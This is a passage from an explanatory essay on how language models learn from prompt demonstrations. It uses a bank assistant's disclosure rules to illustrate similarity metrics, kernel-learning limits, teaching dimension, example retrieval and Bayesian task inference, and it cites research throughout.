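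Training also determines which features count. Another theorem covers linear functions that depend on only some directions in the input. For these functions, the best $M$ gives the other directions no weight, however much the inputs vary along them. The proof covers only noiseless labels or prompts with two examples, but the experiments went further. When only two of ten input dimensions affected the labels, trained layers learned to ignore most of what was irrelevant, for both linear and curved functions.

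If language models work in a similar way, training has largely fixed the metric before the prompt writer chooses any examples. Suppose that in a model's training text, a question's topic usually predicted the reply better than any conflict of interest behind the question did. The model's $M$ would then be more like the first matrix in the bank example, and including example B for the principle it illustrates might have little effect.

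### Can the prompt change the metric?

This argument is too simple for a real language model, which has many layers. Collins and colleagues studied only one layer because, with several, the inputs being compared change from layer to layer. Earlier layers have mixed other parts of the prompt into each vector by the time a later layer applies its $M$, as the effects of demonstration order suggest.

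A little algebra shows what this could do. Suppose the earlier layers multiply each input by a matrix $D$ that depends on the prompt. The later layer then computes

$$(Dx_i)^T M (Dx)=x_i^T\,(D^T M D)\,x$$

and the effective metric is $D^T M D$. If the demonstrations somehow lead the earlier layers to halve the topic feature and double the norm feature, the diagonal of the original matrix changes from 2 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.8. Example B's share of the weight rises from 14% to 57%, although none of the model's weights has changed. What training fixes is the procedure that produces the metric, and that procedure may respond to the prompt.

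Theory suggests that such a response would be very useful. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two simple learners on tasks where the label depends on a single direction $a$ in the input, and $a$ differs from prompt to prompt. Both have one attention layer. The kernel learner first transforms every input with a fixed nonlinear map, and then compares the results. The feature learner works on the original inputs and computes

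$$u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i^T W x$$

The learner then passes $u$ through a curve that it learned in training. The matrix $W$ is fixed, but the sum of the terms $y_i x_i$ depends on the demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the parts of the inputs at right angles to $a$ tend to cancel out, so the sum points closer to $a$. The demonstrations thus show which direction matters, and the learner responds to the new input according to its position along that direction.

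The kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ demonstrations to learn a degree-$k$ component of the function relating $a$ to the label, while the feature learner needs on the order of $d$ to learn all the components together. With $d = 100$ dimensions and $k = 3$, that is roughly a million demonstrations against a hundred, ignoring constant factors. But the kernel learner could be more accurate on tasks it had seen in training, if there were few of them and plenty of training data.

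However, in-context learning is possible with a fixed set of features. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained kernel machines to predict linear functions from examples in a prompt. Their kernel compares whole prompts with training prompts, not the examples within one prompt. With little training data, the machines learned only the average of the training tasks. With more, they came close to ridge regression, which is a standard way to fit a linear function to examples and also works on new tasks. With still more, they began to memorize the training tasks, so their answers moved towards the nearest training task and their error on new tasks rose again.

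A model at this last stage uses the demonstrations only to choose among familiar tasks. Whether it reaches that stage depends partly on how varied its training was. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this with small transformers in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space that related inputs to labels, and each prompt held up to 50 examples. The researchers trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on directions at all angles from it, up to the opposite direction.

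When the training angle was below about 120°, the models did well on the directions they had trained on and worse on others, though some of the ability carried over once the angle reached 45°. Above 120°, they did about equally well on every direction. Noisy labels raised the threshold to about 135°, but it was the same for models with two, three and ten layers. Extra layers may let a model adapt its metric to the prompt, but here they did not reduce the variety of training the models needed.

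The threshold is less impressive than it sounds, because 120° covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, though, and the threshold was about the same. Goddard and colleagues also cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on new tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. That fits the theorem about ignored directions, since training doesn't teach a model to track a feature that never affected a label.

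Language models train on text far more varied than these tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar, for example, disclosing a commission is to refusing a bribe. Still, the toy results suggest that demonstrations should work best when they direct a model to a distinction it already makes.

### Topics or values?

It therefore matters whether models already distinguish situations by the values at stake or mostly by topic. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for such distinctions in three small base models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Each probe had to separate sentences about one of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness or loyalty, from neutral sentences on the same topics. In the two models with 16 layers, every probe reached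 100% accuracy at some layer, although each test had only 16 sentences.

The neutral sentences matched the moral ones in topic, so the probes must have relied on something other than topic. The directions they found for the six concerns were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for six other concepts, including tense and grammaticality, was only 0.013. The overlap might reflect morality, or just that moral sentences tend to be emotional. The study did not test the effect of emotion separately.

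Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probe directions for different dilemmas were somewhat more similar when the dilemmas shared a concern (0.273) than when they didn't (0.196). But the two concerns in a dilemma accounted for only about 12% of its direction, so most of what the probe picked up was more specific than those concerns.

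*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger interpretation, that models separate moral concerns much as people do when they label text. Moral psychologists sort these concerns into two broad families, one protecting individuals and the other binding groups. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these families, but the test was too small to detect them reliably. A model could also separate the concerns as people do without grouping them as the theory predicts.

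Neither study shows that values have much influence on how a model judges similarity. In the bank example, a probe could identify the conflict of interest perfectly even though the first matrix gives it a tenth of the weight it gives the topic. To find out which situations a model treats alike, researchers have to change its behavior in one situation and see how it behaves in others.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did this on a large scale, using training instead of prompts. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights on 49 of those values, one value at a time. One training method used 4,000 pairs of better and worse responses for each value. The other had the model imitate responses to about 5,000 prompts.

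The researchers then tested every trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. This produced a 49-by-66 table of scores for each combination of model and method. A score of 0.5 means training on one value corrected half of the cases in which the model had acted against another. A negative score means training on the first value made the model follow the second less often.

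Values with similar descriptions hardly improved together, which suggests that the metric does not follow the ordinary meaning of words. The rank correlation between similarity of description and the scores was only 0.05. Methods that used the model's activations as it applied the values in particular situations reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, because a similarity measure must be symmetric and the scores are not (training on honesty might help fairness more than the reverse).

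Part of the improvement came from looking at behavior. When the researchers gave a text-comparison program examples of responses that supported or opposed each value, it predicted the scores much better than a similar program did from descriptions. Someone who picks demonstrations because the principles behind them sound alike could therefore badly misjudge which ones the model will treat as related. Still, a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the pattern unexplained, and similarity might work differently for examples in a prompt.

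In one experiment that did involve the prompt, they trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into its conversations a message that violated the set. The model was more likely to return to its values when the six had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43 with resistance to the message). Similarity of description made no significant difference. The similarities between values were also much the same across the four models and both training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. If that holds more widely, a prompt writer who finds out which values one model treats as related may not have to work this out again for the next model.

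### Retrieving examples by their norms

A prompt writer who can't change a model's similarity metric can still choose different demonstrations for each new input. Companies often leave this choice to a retrieval program that searches a collection of stored examples. The program's own metric determines which examples enter the prompt, and the model's metric then determines how much each one counts.

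Most retrieval programs look for text with a similar meaning, which tends to favor topic. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, tried to take a group's norms into account as well. Members of the group rate several possible responses to each stored question, and the program ranks a stored question $x'$ for a new input $x$ by

$$w_d\,d(x,x')+w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x')+w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x')+c$$

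Here $d$ is the usual distance in meaning. Stability measures how closely the group's members agree about the responses, and contrast measures how strongly they prefer some responses to others. The program fits the weights $w_d$, $w_s$ and $w_c$ and the constant $c$ so that questions rank well when the group's preferences on them resemble its preferences for the new input.

Both added terms depend only on the stored question. They favor examples on which the group has clear and strong views, whatever norm the new input raises. The bank's savings question and the mortgage question both involve a conflict of interest, but the formula would not bring them any closer for that reason.

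The researchers collected ratings from 544 people in four American groups, divided by party and religious practice, and had 120 others judge the final responses. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the method scored 0.053 points higher than ordinary retrieval on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Both Republican groups gained 0.16 points, but the gain was significant only for non-religious Republicans, and barely so ($p=0.044$). Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing.

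With ordinary retrieval, both Democratic groups preferred the responses written with examples, but both Republican groups preferred those written without them, even though the examples reflected each group's own ratings. With the new method, all four groups preferred the responses written with examples. However, the best version also changed the prompt by showing the model a response the group disliked beside one it liked, so the retrieval formula may not account for all of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues pooled the four groups into one, choosing examples by similarity of meaning was largely enough.

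To retrieve its savings example when a customer asks about mortgages, the bank would need a program that scores both questions for conflict of interest. It could use another model to label each stored conversation with the norm at stake, then match new questions by label. Even then, the assistant's own similarity metric would determine how much the savings example affected the reply.

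## What can examples not convey to a learner that goes by similarity?

A learner that goes by similarity has at least five limits, and a few lines of mathematics are enough to derive most of them. They apply to two kinds of learner. One is the weighted average from the earlier sections. The other is a kernel machine, which computes

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$$

and chooses the constant $b$ and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to fit the examples. A coefficient can be larger than the example's label or have the opposite sign, so a kernel machine is more flexible than an average. A language model is neither of these, but the limits indicate what it would fail to learn if it used demonstrations only by comparing them with the new input.

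### A weighted average stays in range

The weights $w_i$ in the Nadaraya-Watson formula are never negative and add up to one. If the lowest label in the prompt is $y_{\min}$ and the highest is $y_{\max}$, then

$$y_{\min}=\sum_i w_i\,y_{\min}\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,y_i\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,y_{\max}=y_{\max}$$

Suppose the bank's demonstrations warn about risky loans, and someone rates the strength of each warning from 0 to 10. The ratings are 2, 4 and 6 for loans of one, two and three times the customer's income. A person would probably continue the pattern and give a warning of strength 8 for a loan of four times income. A learner that takes a weighted average of the demonstrated ratings can't go above 6, however risky the loan.

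*Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of error boundary bias. Near the edge of the data, all the examples lie on one side of the new input, so their average is systematically off. The standard remedy is to fit a straight line to the nearby examples and read off its value at the new input. If the three loans count equally in the fit, their weights in the prediction are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, and the answer is 8. The remedy works because it allows negative weights, which ordinary attention does not.

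An average can also fall between two acceptable responses. If half of the relevant demonstrations disclose the full commission and half decline to recommend anything, the average is a recommendation that discloses half the commission, which satisfies neither policy. *Settling* (2026) points out that when a single average is the final answer, nothing in the procedure can reject a bad compromise. A language model has some protection because it picks tokens according to probabilities. If it averages the probabilities of whole responses, it will give one of the two responses instead of a blend, but it can never give a response that appears in no demonstration.

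The same constraint holds inside a transformer. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) notes that an attention head's output can't leave the region that its value vectors span. But later layers can transform that output into something quite different, so the constraint on each head doesn't apply to the model's replies.

### Cases the metric treats as identical

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in a feature that has no weight in the metric. Then $K(x,x_i)=K(x',x_i)$ for every example, so each kind of learner gives $x$ and $x'$ the same answer. More examples can change that answer, but it will still be the same for both inputs. If the right responses differ, the learner gets at least one of the inputs wrong.

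Balcan, Blum and Srebro (2008), in *A Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions*, give an example that adapts easily to the bank. Half of all questions involve a conflict of interest, and the assistant should make a disclosure only then. Three quarters of the questions with a conflict are about mortgages and the rest are about savings, while the proportions are reversed for questions without one. If the similarity metric depends only on topic, the best the assistant can do is disclose on every mortgage question and no savings question. It will then be right 75% of the time, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

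Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) showed in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* that any part of a rule that a kernel can't express acts like random noise in the labels. If a kernel machine fits this apparent noise too closely, adding examples can increase its errors until it has enough of them to average the noise out.

### Rules that flip between neighbors

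Going by similarity makes sense only if similar inputs usually call for similar responses. When they don't, a learner can need many examples. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux show in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel needs at least $k$ examples if the right answer changes between yes and no at least $2k$ times along some straight line through the inputs.

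In the proof, each example contributes a bell-shaped bump to the machine's output. Along a straight line the bump is still bell-shaped, centered at the point on the line closest to the example. An earlier theorem by Schmitt shows that a constant plus $k$ such bumps of equal width can equal zero at most $2k$ times. The output must cross zero whenever the answer changes, so $2k$ changes require at least $k$ bumps. For instance, if the bank's answer flipped 40 times as a customer's balance rose, the machine would need at least 20 examples.

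The parity rule is a much worse case. It labels an input "yes" if an even number of its $d$ yes-or-no features are present. Changing any one feature reverses the label, so an input's closest neighbors all have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues proved that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least $2^{d-1}$ examples, half of all possible inputs, to get parity right everywhere. That is 512 examples with 10 features and 524,288 with 20.

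The proof starts with the case where there is no constant $b$. Every possible input then needs its own coefficient, whose sign matches the right answer. Adding the constant can make up for missing examples whose answer is yes or for missing examples whose answer is no, but not for both. The theorem assumes that every bump has the same width and is centered on a possible input. If the machine could put its bumps anywhere, $d+1$ bumps would be enough, but in a prompt the centers are the demonstrations.

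Many bank account numbers contain a check digit, chosen so that changing any one digit makes a valid number invalid. An assistant that went by similarity could see thousands of valid numbers and still be unable to tell whether the next one was valid.

Real transformers have trouble with parity too, though perhaps for other reasons. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to learn yes-or-no rules from examples in the prompt. On conjunctions, where the answer is yes only if several conditions hold, the transformers reached 100% accuracy with about 70 examples, compared with 81% for nearest-neighbor lookup. But when the answer was the parity of two features out of ten, they reached only 54% with about 140 examples, while lookup reached 82% and a simple network trained directly on the examples reached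 100%. So the transformers had learned to do more than lookup on conjunctions, and reliance on similar examples can't fully explain their failure on parity.

### The cost of many dimensions

Even a rule that changes gradually can take a great many examples if inputs differ in many ways. Suppose the rule's Lipschitz constant is $L$, the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ examples are spread over $d$ dimensions. A learner with bandwidth $h$ averages examples up to a distance of about $h$, whose true values can differ from the right answer by about $Lh$. About $nh^d$ examples lie within that distance, so averaging reduces the variance of the noise to about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. Ignoring constant factors, the expected squared error is then

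$$L^2h^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{nh^d}$$

The first term comes from bias and the second from variance, as in the previous section. Their sum is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which makes the squared error proportional to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. Halving this error takes $2^{(d+2)/2}$ times as many examples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions, 64 times in ten and 2,048 times in twenty. In ten dimensions, going from 8 demonstrations to 16 reduces the squared error by only about 11%.

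Shen and colleagues proved that a transformer trained on enough tasks can reach this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can do better in the worst case without further assumptions about the rule. For smoother rules, Bengio and colleagues give a faster rate of $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 11 times as many examples. According to Zuo and colleagues, a plain average loses some of this advantage when the rule is steep near the edge of the data, and needs at least about 20 times as many examples to halve the error there, while fitting local straight lines still needs only about 11 times as many.

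The relevant $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A model may represent a customer's question with thousands of numbers, but if the bank's questions vary mainly in topic, urgency and the customer's experience, $d$ is closer to three. The rates also describe the hardest rules of a given smoothness, so a particular rule may need far fewer examples to learn.

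### Patterns that a kernel learns late

A kernel does not learn all parts of a rule at the same speed. Canatar and colleagues analyze this by writing the rule as a sum of basic patterns called eigenfunctions. A pattern $\phi$ is an eigenfunction if smoothing it with the kernel gives back the same pattern, multiplied by a number $\eta$ called its eigenvalue:

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi(x')\,p(x')\,dx'=\eta\,\phi(x)$$

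Here $p$ is how common each input is. Smoothing with a kernel such as the Gaussian preserves broad patterns fairly well, so they have large eigenvalues. It mostly cancels out patterns that vary rapidly, so they have small ones.

With $n$ examples, kernel regression on average recovers a fraction

$$\frac{n\eta}{n\eta+\kappa}$$

of each pattern, where $\kappa$ depends on the kernel, on the number of examples and on how strongly the method discourages complicated fits. To use made-up numbers, let $\kappa$ be 1 and $n$ be 100. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.1 then appears at 91% of its true strength, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.001 at only 9%. Spectral bias is this tendency to learn patterns with large eigenvalues first.

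With many common kernels, learning a pattern of degree $k$ takes about $D^k$ examples when the inputs are spread evenly over $D$ dimensions. The number grows at the same rate for Gu and colleagues' kernel learner in the previous section. In a degree-one pattern, each feature contributes separately, as when the assistant replies more gently to customers who sound more anxious. A degree-two pattern depends on pairs of features. "Mention the commission unless the customer already knows about it" contains one, because what the customer knows matters only if there is a commission.

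A kernel learns a whole rule from fewer examples when more of the rule consists of patterns with large eigenvalues, a property called task-model alignment. Canatar and colleagues measured this on images of handwritten digits, and their kernel needed fewer examples to distinguish 0 from 1 than to distinguish 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two pairs, but more of the rule for 0 and 1 lay in the top few patterns.

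Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, found a related effect in models that learn linear functions from a prompt. Each task is a direction in the input space. They derived a formula for the error of a simplified attention layer, with one term that depends on how well the test tasks match the directions that were common in training. In a rough version of that term, a direction with one-ninth the training variance of another contributes nine times as much error. Their full measure of the match also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers. When the match was poor, training the simplified model on more varied tasks sometimes increased its error.

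### When similarity is enough

These limits do not mean that similarity is a bad guide in general. Balcan and colleagues give a condition under which it works. Suppose similarity scores run from −1 to 1, and take the average similarity of an input to random examples with the same label and to random examples with the other label. If the first average is higher by at least $\gamma$ for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, then

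$$\frac{16}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

random examples of each label are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner that simply compares the two averages will have an error rate of at most $\epsilon+\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, that is about 240 examples of each label for a gap of 0.5 and about 1,500 for a gap of 0.2. These numbers are guarantees, so fewer will often do.

The number of dimensions and the complexity of the rule do not appear in the formula, and they matter only if they reduce the gap. The formula also allows the similarity of A to B to differ from the similarity of B to A, as it can with attention scores. The metric that registers only topic satisfies the condition for three quarters of the bank's questions. The remaining quarter make up $\epsilon$, which adding examples does not reduce.

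A second, weaker version of the condition requires only that a gap appear when some examples count for more than others, even if nobody knows the right weights in advance. A savings question then needs to resemble only a few typical cases of disclosure. But the learner has to do more than average the similarities. It uses a sample of examples as landmarks, describes each input by its similarity to them, and fits a linear rule to those similarities.

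Carefully chosen examples can do far better than random ones. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the number of examples a teacher needs to convey the hardest rule in the class to teach. The learner knows the class and may adopt any rule in it that fits the examples.

Suppose the bank waives a fee only for customers who are students, have held an account for a year and have asked for the waiver. The bank records 20 yes-or-no features about each customer, which allow over a million combinations. If the learner knows that the rule requires certain features and ignores the rest, four examples are enough. As with the landlord in the first section, these are one acceptance, plus one refusal for each condition. The accepted customer has only the three required features, and each refused customer has only two of them. In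 general, a rule with $r$ conditions takes $r+1$ examples, or $r$ if it uses every feature.

A nearest-neighbor learner that counts differing features also gets all million cases right from these four examples, without using any information about the class. A customer who qualifies is always one feature closer to the accepted customer than to any of the refused ones. A customer who lacks a condition is always one feature closer to the refused customer who lacks the same condition than to the accepted one.

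A weighted average does as well only if its bandwidth is narrow, because three of the four examples are refusals. If each differing feature divides an example's weight by 2.7, a customer who qualifies has only a 47% chance of getting the waiver. The chance rises to 87% if each differing feature divides the weight by 20.

Not every compact rule is so easy to teach. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that for some rules built from "and" and "or", the number of examples needed to teach them grows exponentially even though the rules stay fairly short.

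It's also unclear how well language models use carefully chosen examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts that began with the smallest set of examples that identifies the rule. After reading such a set, the models answered perfectly, even when the rule was the parity of a few features. Transformers trained only on random examples of conjunctions could not take advantage of such sets. The researchers also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 with ordinary examples. On rules with up to seven features, these models did at least as well as nearest-neighbor lookup. All three are old, and a newer model that reasons in writing before it answers might do much better.

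### Which specifications suit examples?

The bank might want to convey several kinds of behavior, and some suit a learner that goes by similarity much better than others.

| What the bank specifies | Example | How well demonstrations convey it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and common cases | Reply politely; disclose mortgage commissions | Well, often with few demonstrations |
| Rare exceptions | Don't sell anything to a recently bereaved customer | Only close to a demonstration of the exception |
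| Absolute prohibitions | Never reveal another customer's balance | As a low rate of violations, but not as "never" |
| Priorities between aims | A fraud warning matters more than brevity | Mainly for the conflicts shown |
| Triggers that depend on a small detail | On a joint account, ask for both holders' consent | Poorly, unless the metric gives the detail a lot of weight |

Tone is the easiest to convey because every demonstration can have the same tone. If every label equals $c$, the weighted average is also $c$, whatever weights the metric assigns, so a single demonstration could be enough. Common cases need a reasonable metric, but new inputs will usually be close to several demonstrations.

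Ordinary demonstrations can outweigh an exception. Suppose a prompt contains 30 ordinary demonstrations in which the assistant suggests a product, and one in which it offers a bereaved customer condolences and sells nothing. Even if a new customer's message matches the exception exactly, if each of the 30 others has a tenth of the exception's weight, together they have three times its weight, and the assistant would follow the exception only 25% of the time. More demonstrations with bereaved customers would help, but not with unrelated exceptions. Bengio and colleagues proved that some related methods, which spread labels through a network of similar cases, can't produce more separate regions with a uniform answer than there are labeled examples. An isolated exception therefore needs at least one demonstration of its own.

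Prohibitions have the opposite problem, since the bank wants to convey that there are no exceptions. Goldman and Kearns consider a learner whose possible rules are "always yes" and "yes except for one input", where the exception could be any input. A teacher can rule out all the exceptions only by showing every possible input. A learner that goes by similarity does better, because it extends refusals to similar requests it hasn't seen. However, an exponential kernel never gives an example zero weight. If a prompt contains ten refusals and ten helpful answers, and each refusal's similarity score is 5 points higher, the helpful answers still get $1/(1+e^5)$ of the weight, or about 0.7%. Over 10,000 such requests, the assistant would reveal a balance about 67 times. Always picking the most probable response would prevent these violations, but not violations where a customer phrases a forbidden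 request to resemble a permitted one.

Priorities are easy to convey to a learner that considers only rankings. Goldman and Kearns studied rules that check a list of $n$ conditions in order and give the answer attached to the first one that holds. Identifying such a rule takes at most $2n-1$ examples, or five for three conditions.

A learner that goes by similarity makes poor use of demonstrations that imply a ranking without showing all of it. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to put warning about fraud first, disclosing commissions second and being brief with hurried customers third. Three demonstrations each raise one of these concerns. In a fourth, which raises fraud and a commission, the assistant warns about fraud. In a fifth, which raises a commission and a hurried customer, it discloses the commission. A person could infer from the last two that fraud also comes before brevity, though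 no demonstration shows this directly.

Now a hurried customer describes what looks like fraud, and no commission is involved. If each shared concern adds 2 to a demonstration's score, the weighted average assigns a probability of 48% to the fraud warning, 27% to disclosing a commission that doesn't exist, and 24% to a brief reply. A demonstration of this conflict would help a lot, but ten concerns make 45 possible pairs.

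Examples convey a rule poorly when it depends on a small detail, because the cases with and without that detail are so similar. Suppose the assistant should ask for both holders' consent only when an account is joint, and a mismatch on this detail reduces an example's weight by only 10%. If the prompt contains equal numbers of otherwise identical demonstrations with and without a joint account, the assistant asks for consent about 53% of the time when the account is joint and 47% of the time when it isn't. Doubling the number of demonstrations of both kinds leaves these figures unchanged, since it doubles the total weight of each kind. A kernel machine could learn the difference by fitting large coefficients, but only late.

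### Does a better representation remove the limits?

The main reply to these arguments is that a language model compares representations built by its earlier layers, not raw text, and a rule that looks erratic in one representation can be smooth in another. For example, to learn parity (whether the number of features present is even or odd) over ten yes-or-no features, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 512 examples. If the representation includes the number of features present, the answer depends only on that number, which ranges from 0 to 10, so nearest-neighbor lookup needs at most 11 examples. If the representation also includes whether that number is even, two examples are enough.

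Honesty might work the same way. If a model has a strong internal feature for conflicts of interest, the rule "disclose any conflict" flips only once along that feature, and the topic hardly matters. The rule is then effectively one-dimensional, and most of it lies in patterns with large eigenvalues. So a good representation can remove the limits from frequent flips, high dimension and spectral bias, if training has produced the right features. There is some evidence that training on text helps with this kind of learning. Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, fixed and trained only new input and output layers. The resulting model learned conjunctions from examples somewhat better than nearest-neighbor lookup, and far better than a transformer of the same size with random weights.

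Bengio and colleagues accept that the limits in their theorem might not apply to a different kind of learner. Parity can be written in a line or two of code, so a learner that preferred rules with short programs could find it from a few examples. To the extent that a language model prefers such rules, it is doing something other than averaging over similar cases.

The other two limits remain even when the model represents the inputs better. A weighted average of the demonstrated responses stays within their range, so the model can go beyond that range only if something other than averaging determines the reply. Demonstrations also can't teach a rule that depends on a detail the representation leaves out. This matters most for rules specific to the bank, such as an exception for one discontinued type of account, because training on general text is unlikely to have produced a feature for such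 details.

No single kernel can suit every rule, either. The eigenvalues add up to the average of $K(x,x)$, the similarity of an input to itself. If that average stays fixed, a larger eigenvalue for one pattern leaves less for the others. A metric that makes honesty easy to learn by giving topics little weight therefore makes it harder to learn a rule that applies only to mortgages. A model whose metric adapts to the prompt could avoid this trade-off, but it would have to infer the right metric from the demonstrations. If they all show honest answers about mortgages, they fit both a general rule of honesty and one limited to mortgages.

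## When the examples fit several rules, which one does the model adopt?

The bank's demonstrations fit a general rule of honesty and a rule limited to mortgages, but they also fit countless stranger rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about evidence in general in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and called it the new riddle of induction. In his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two rules imply different colors for any emerald first examined after that date.

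Goodman argued that whether grue or green seems artificial depends on which words you start with. If you start with "green" and "blue", you have to mention a date to define grue. He defined a second word, "bleen", which applies to a thing if it is blue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the artificial one. Goodman thought people rely on words like "green" because they have long used them to make predictions, which they haven't done with "grue".

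The bank has the same problem. The rule "Be honest about conflicts of interest until the end of the year, then hide them" fits every demonstration the bank could write this year, so adding more won't rule it out. If a model doesn't adopt that rule, the reason must lie outside the demonstrations, most likely in the model's training. Training plays roughly the role for the model that Goodman thought past use plays for people.

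### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that each training document follows a hidden concept, which determines what tends to come after what. Short biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to work out which concept a document follows. If it then reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same ability leads it to "Polish". In symbols,

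$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would produce next, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. If two concepts make the demonstrations equally probable, the ratio of their weights equals the ratio of their priors.

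Suppose the rule about mortgages has a prior probability of 50%, the rule about legal requirements 30% and the honesty rule 20%, and the bank's eight demonstrations are equally probable under all three. The demonstrations then leave these probabilities unchanged. The assistant has a 50% chance of disclosing the commission when asked about insurance, because the legal and honesty rules both require it. It has a 20% chance of disclosing the bank's interest when asked about the friend's advice to move to a rival bank, because only the honesty rule requires that.

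This is still a weighted average, but the weights apply to rules instead of demonstrations, so the answer can go beyond anything in the prompt. A learner that averaged the bank's loan warnings could never exceed the strongest one it had seen, but one that inferred "the warning's strength is twice the ratio of loan to income" could give a stronger warning for a higher ratio.

Prompts look odd to a model trained on documents. Biographies, for example, do not usually go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still reaches the best possible answers as demonstrations accumulate, as long as each demonstration adds more information about the concept than the odd transitions between demonstrations remove. With $n$ demonstrations, a rival concept's weight relative to the right one changes by a factor of about $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average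 log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. The condition makes $r$ negative for every rival, so their relative weights shrink exponentially. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs, as well as the responses, carry information about the concept.

Xie and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the error stays small even if some rival rules remain plausible, because those rules predict nearly the same outputs. However, the proof assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the demonstrations. If that source contains only mortgage questions, two rules that agree about mortgages but disagree about savings would count as harmless rivals. The theorem therefore doesn't assure a bank that its demonstrations will cover unfamiliar cases.

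The theory also requires the right concept to be among those the model learned in training, because a concept with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy rose from 60% for a model with 4 layers to 85% for one with 16. But when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text, in-context learning failed.

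Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derive a more general version for numerical functions. Each prompt contains examples of one function, which belongs to one of several types, such as straight lines or curves. By a standard result in statistics, the predictor with the lowest average squared error is the posterior mean, which averages the predictions of all the possible functions according to how probable each is. The error of any model then splits into two parts:

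error = gap between the model and the Bayesian predictor + uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian predictor

More training can shrink the gap, but the remaining uncertainty shrinks only with more demonstrations. Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the part caused by uncertainty about the function's type falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, $k$. Its main term is proportional to $e^{-Dk/2}$, where $D$ is the average evidence per demonstration for the right type over its closest rival. If $D$ is 0.5, this factor is about 0.14 after eight demonstrations and 0.02 after sixteen. In their experiments, a transformer built like GPT-2 stayed close to the exact Bayesian answer, and after a few demonstrations it was nearly as accurate as a predictor given the type in advance.

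The theorem requires $D$ to be greater than zero, but $D$ is zero when a rival rule fits every demonstration as well as the right rule does, and the factor then stays at 1. The word "provably" in the title is also a little too strong for language models. The proof shows which predictor is best, and that a simplified transformer trained on enough prompts of this kind approaches it. Language models train on ordinary text, where nobody can compute the ideal answer for comparison.

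### Recognizing a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model pick out a rule it already knows or learn a new one, which is harder. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning, and separate them by changing the labels. With random labels, a model can still recognize the kind of task and use what it already knows, but it can't learn anything from how inputs and labels are paired. When arbitrary symbols replace the labels and nothing else hints at the task, the model has little to use except the pairing. The researchers tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

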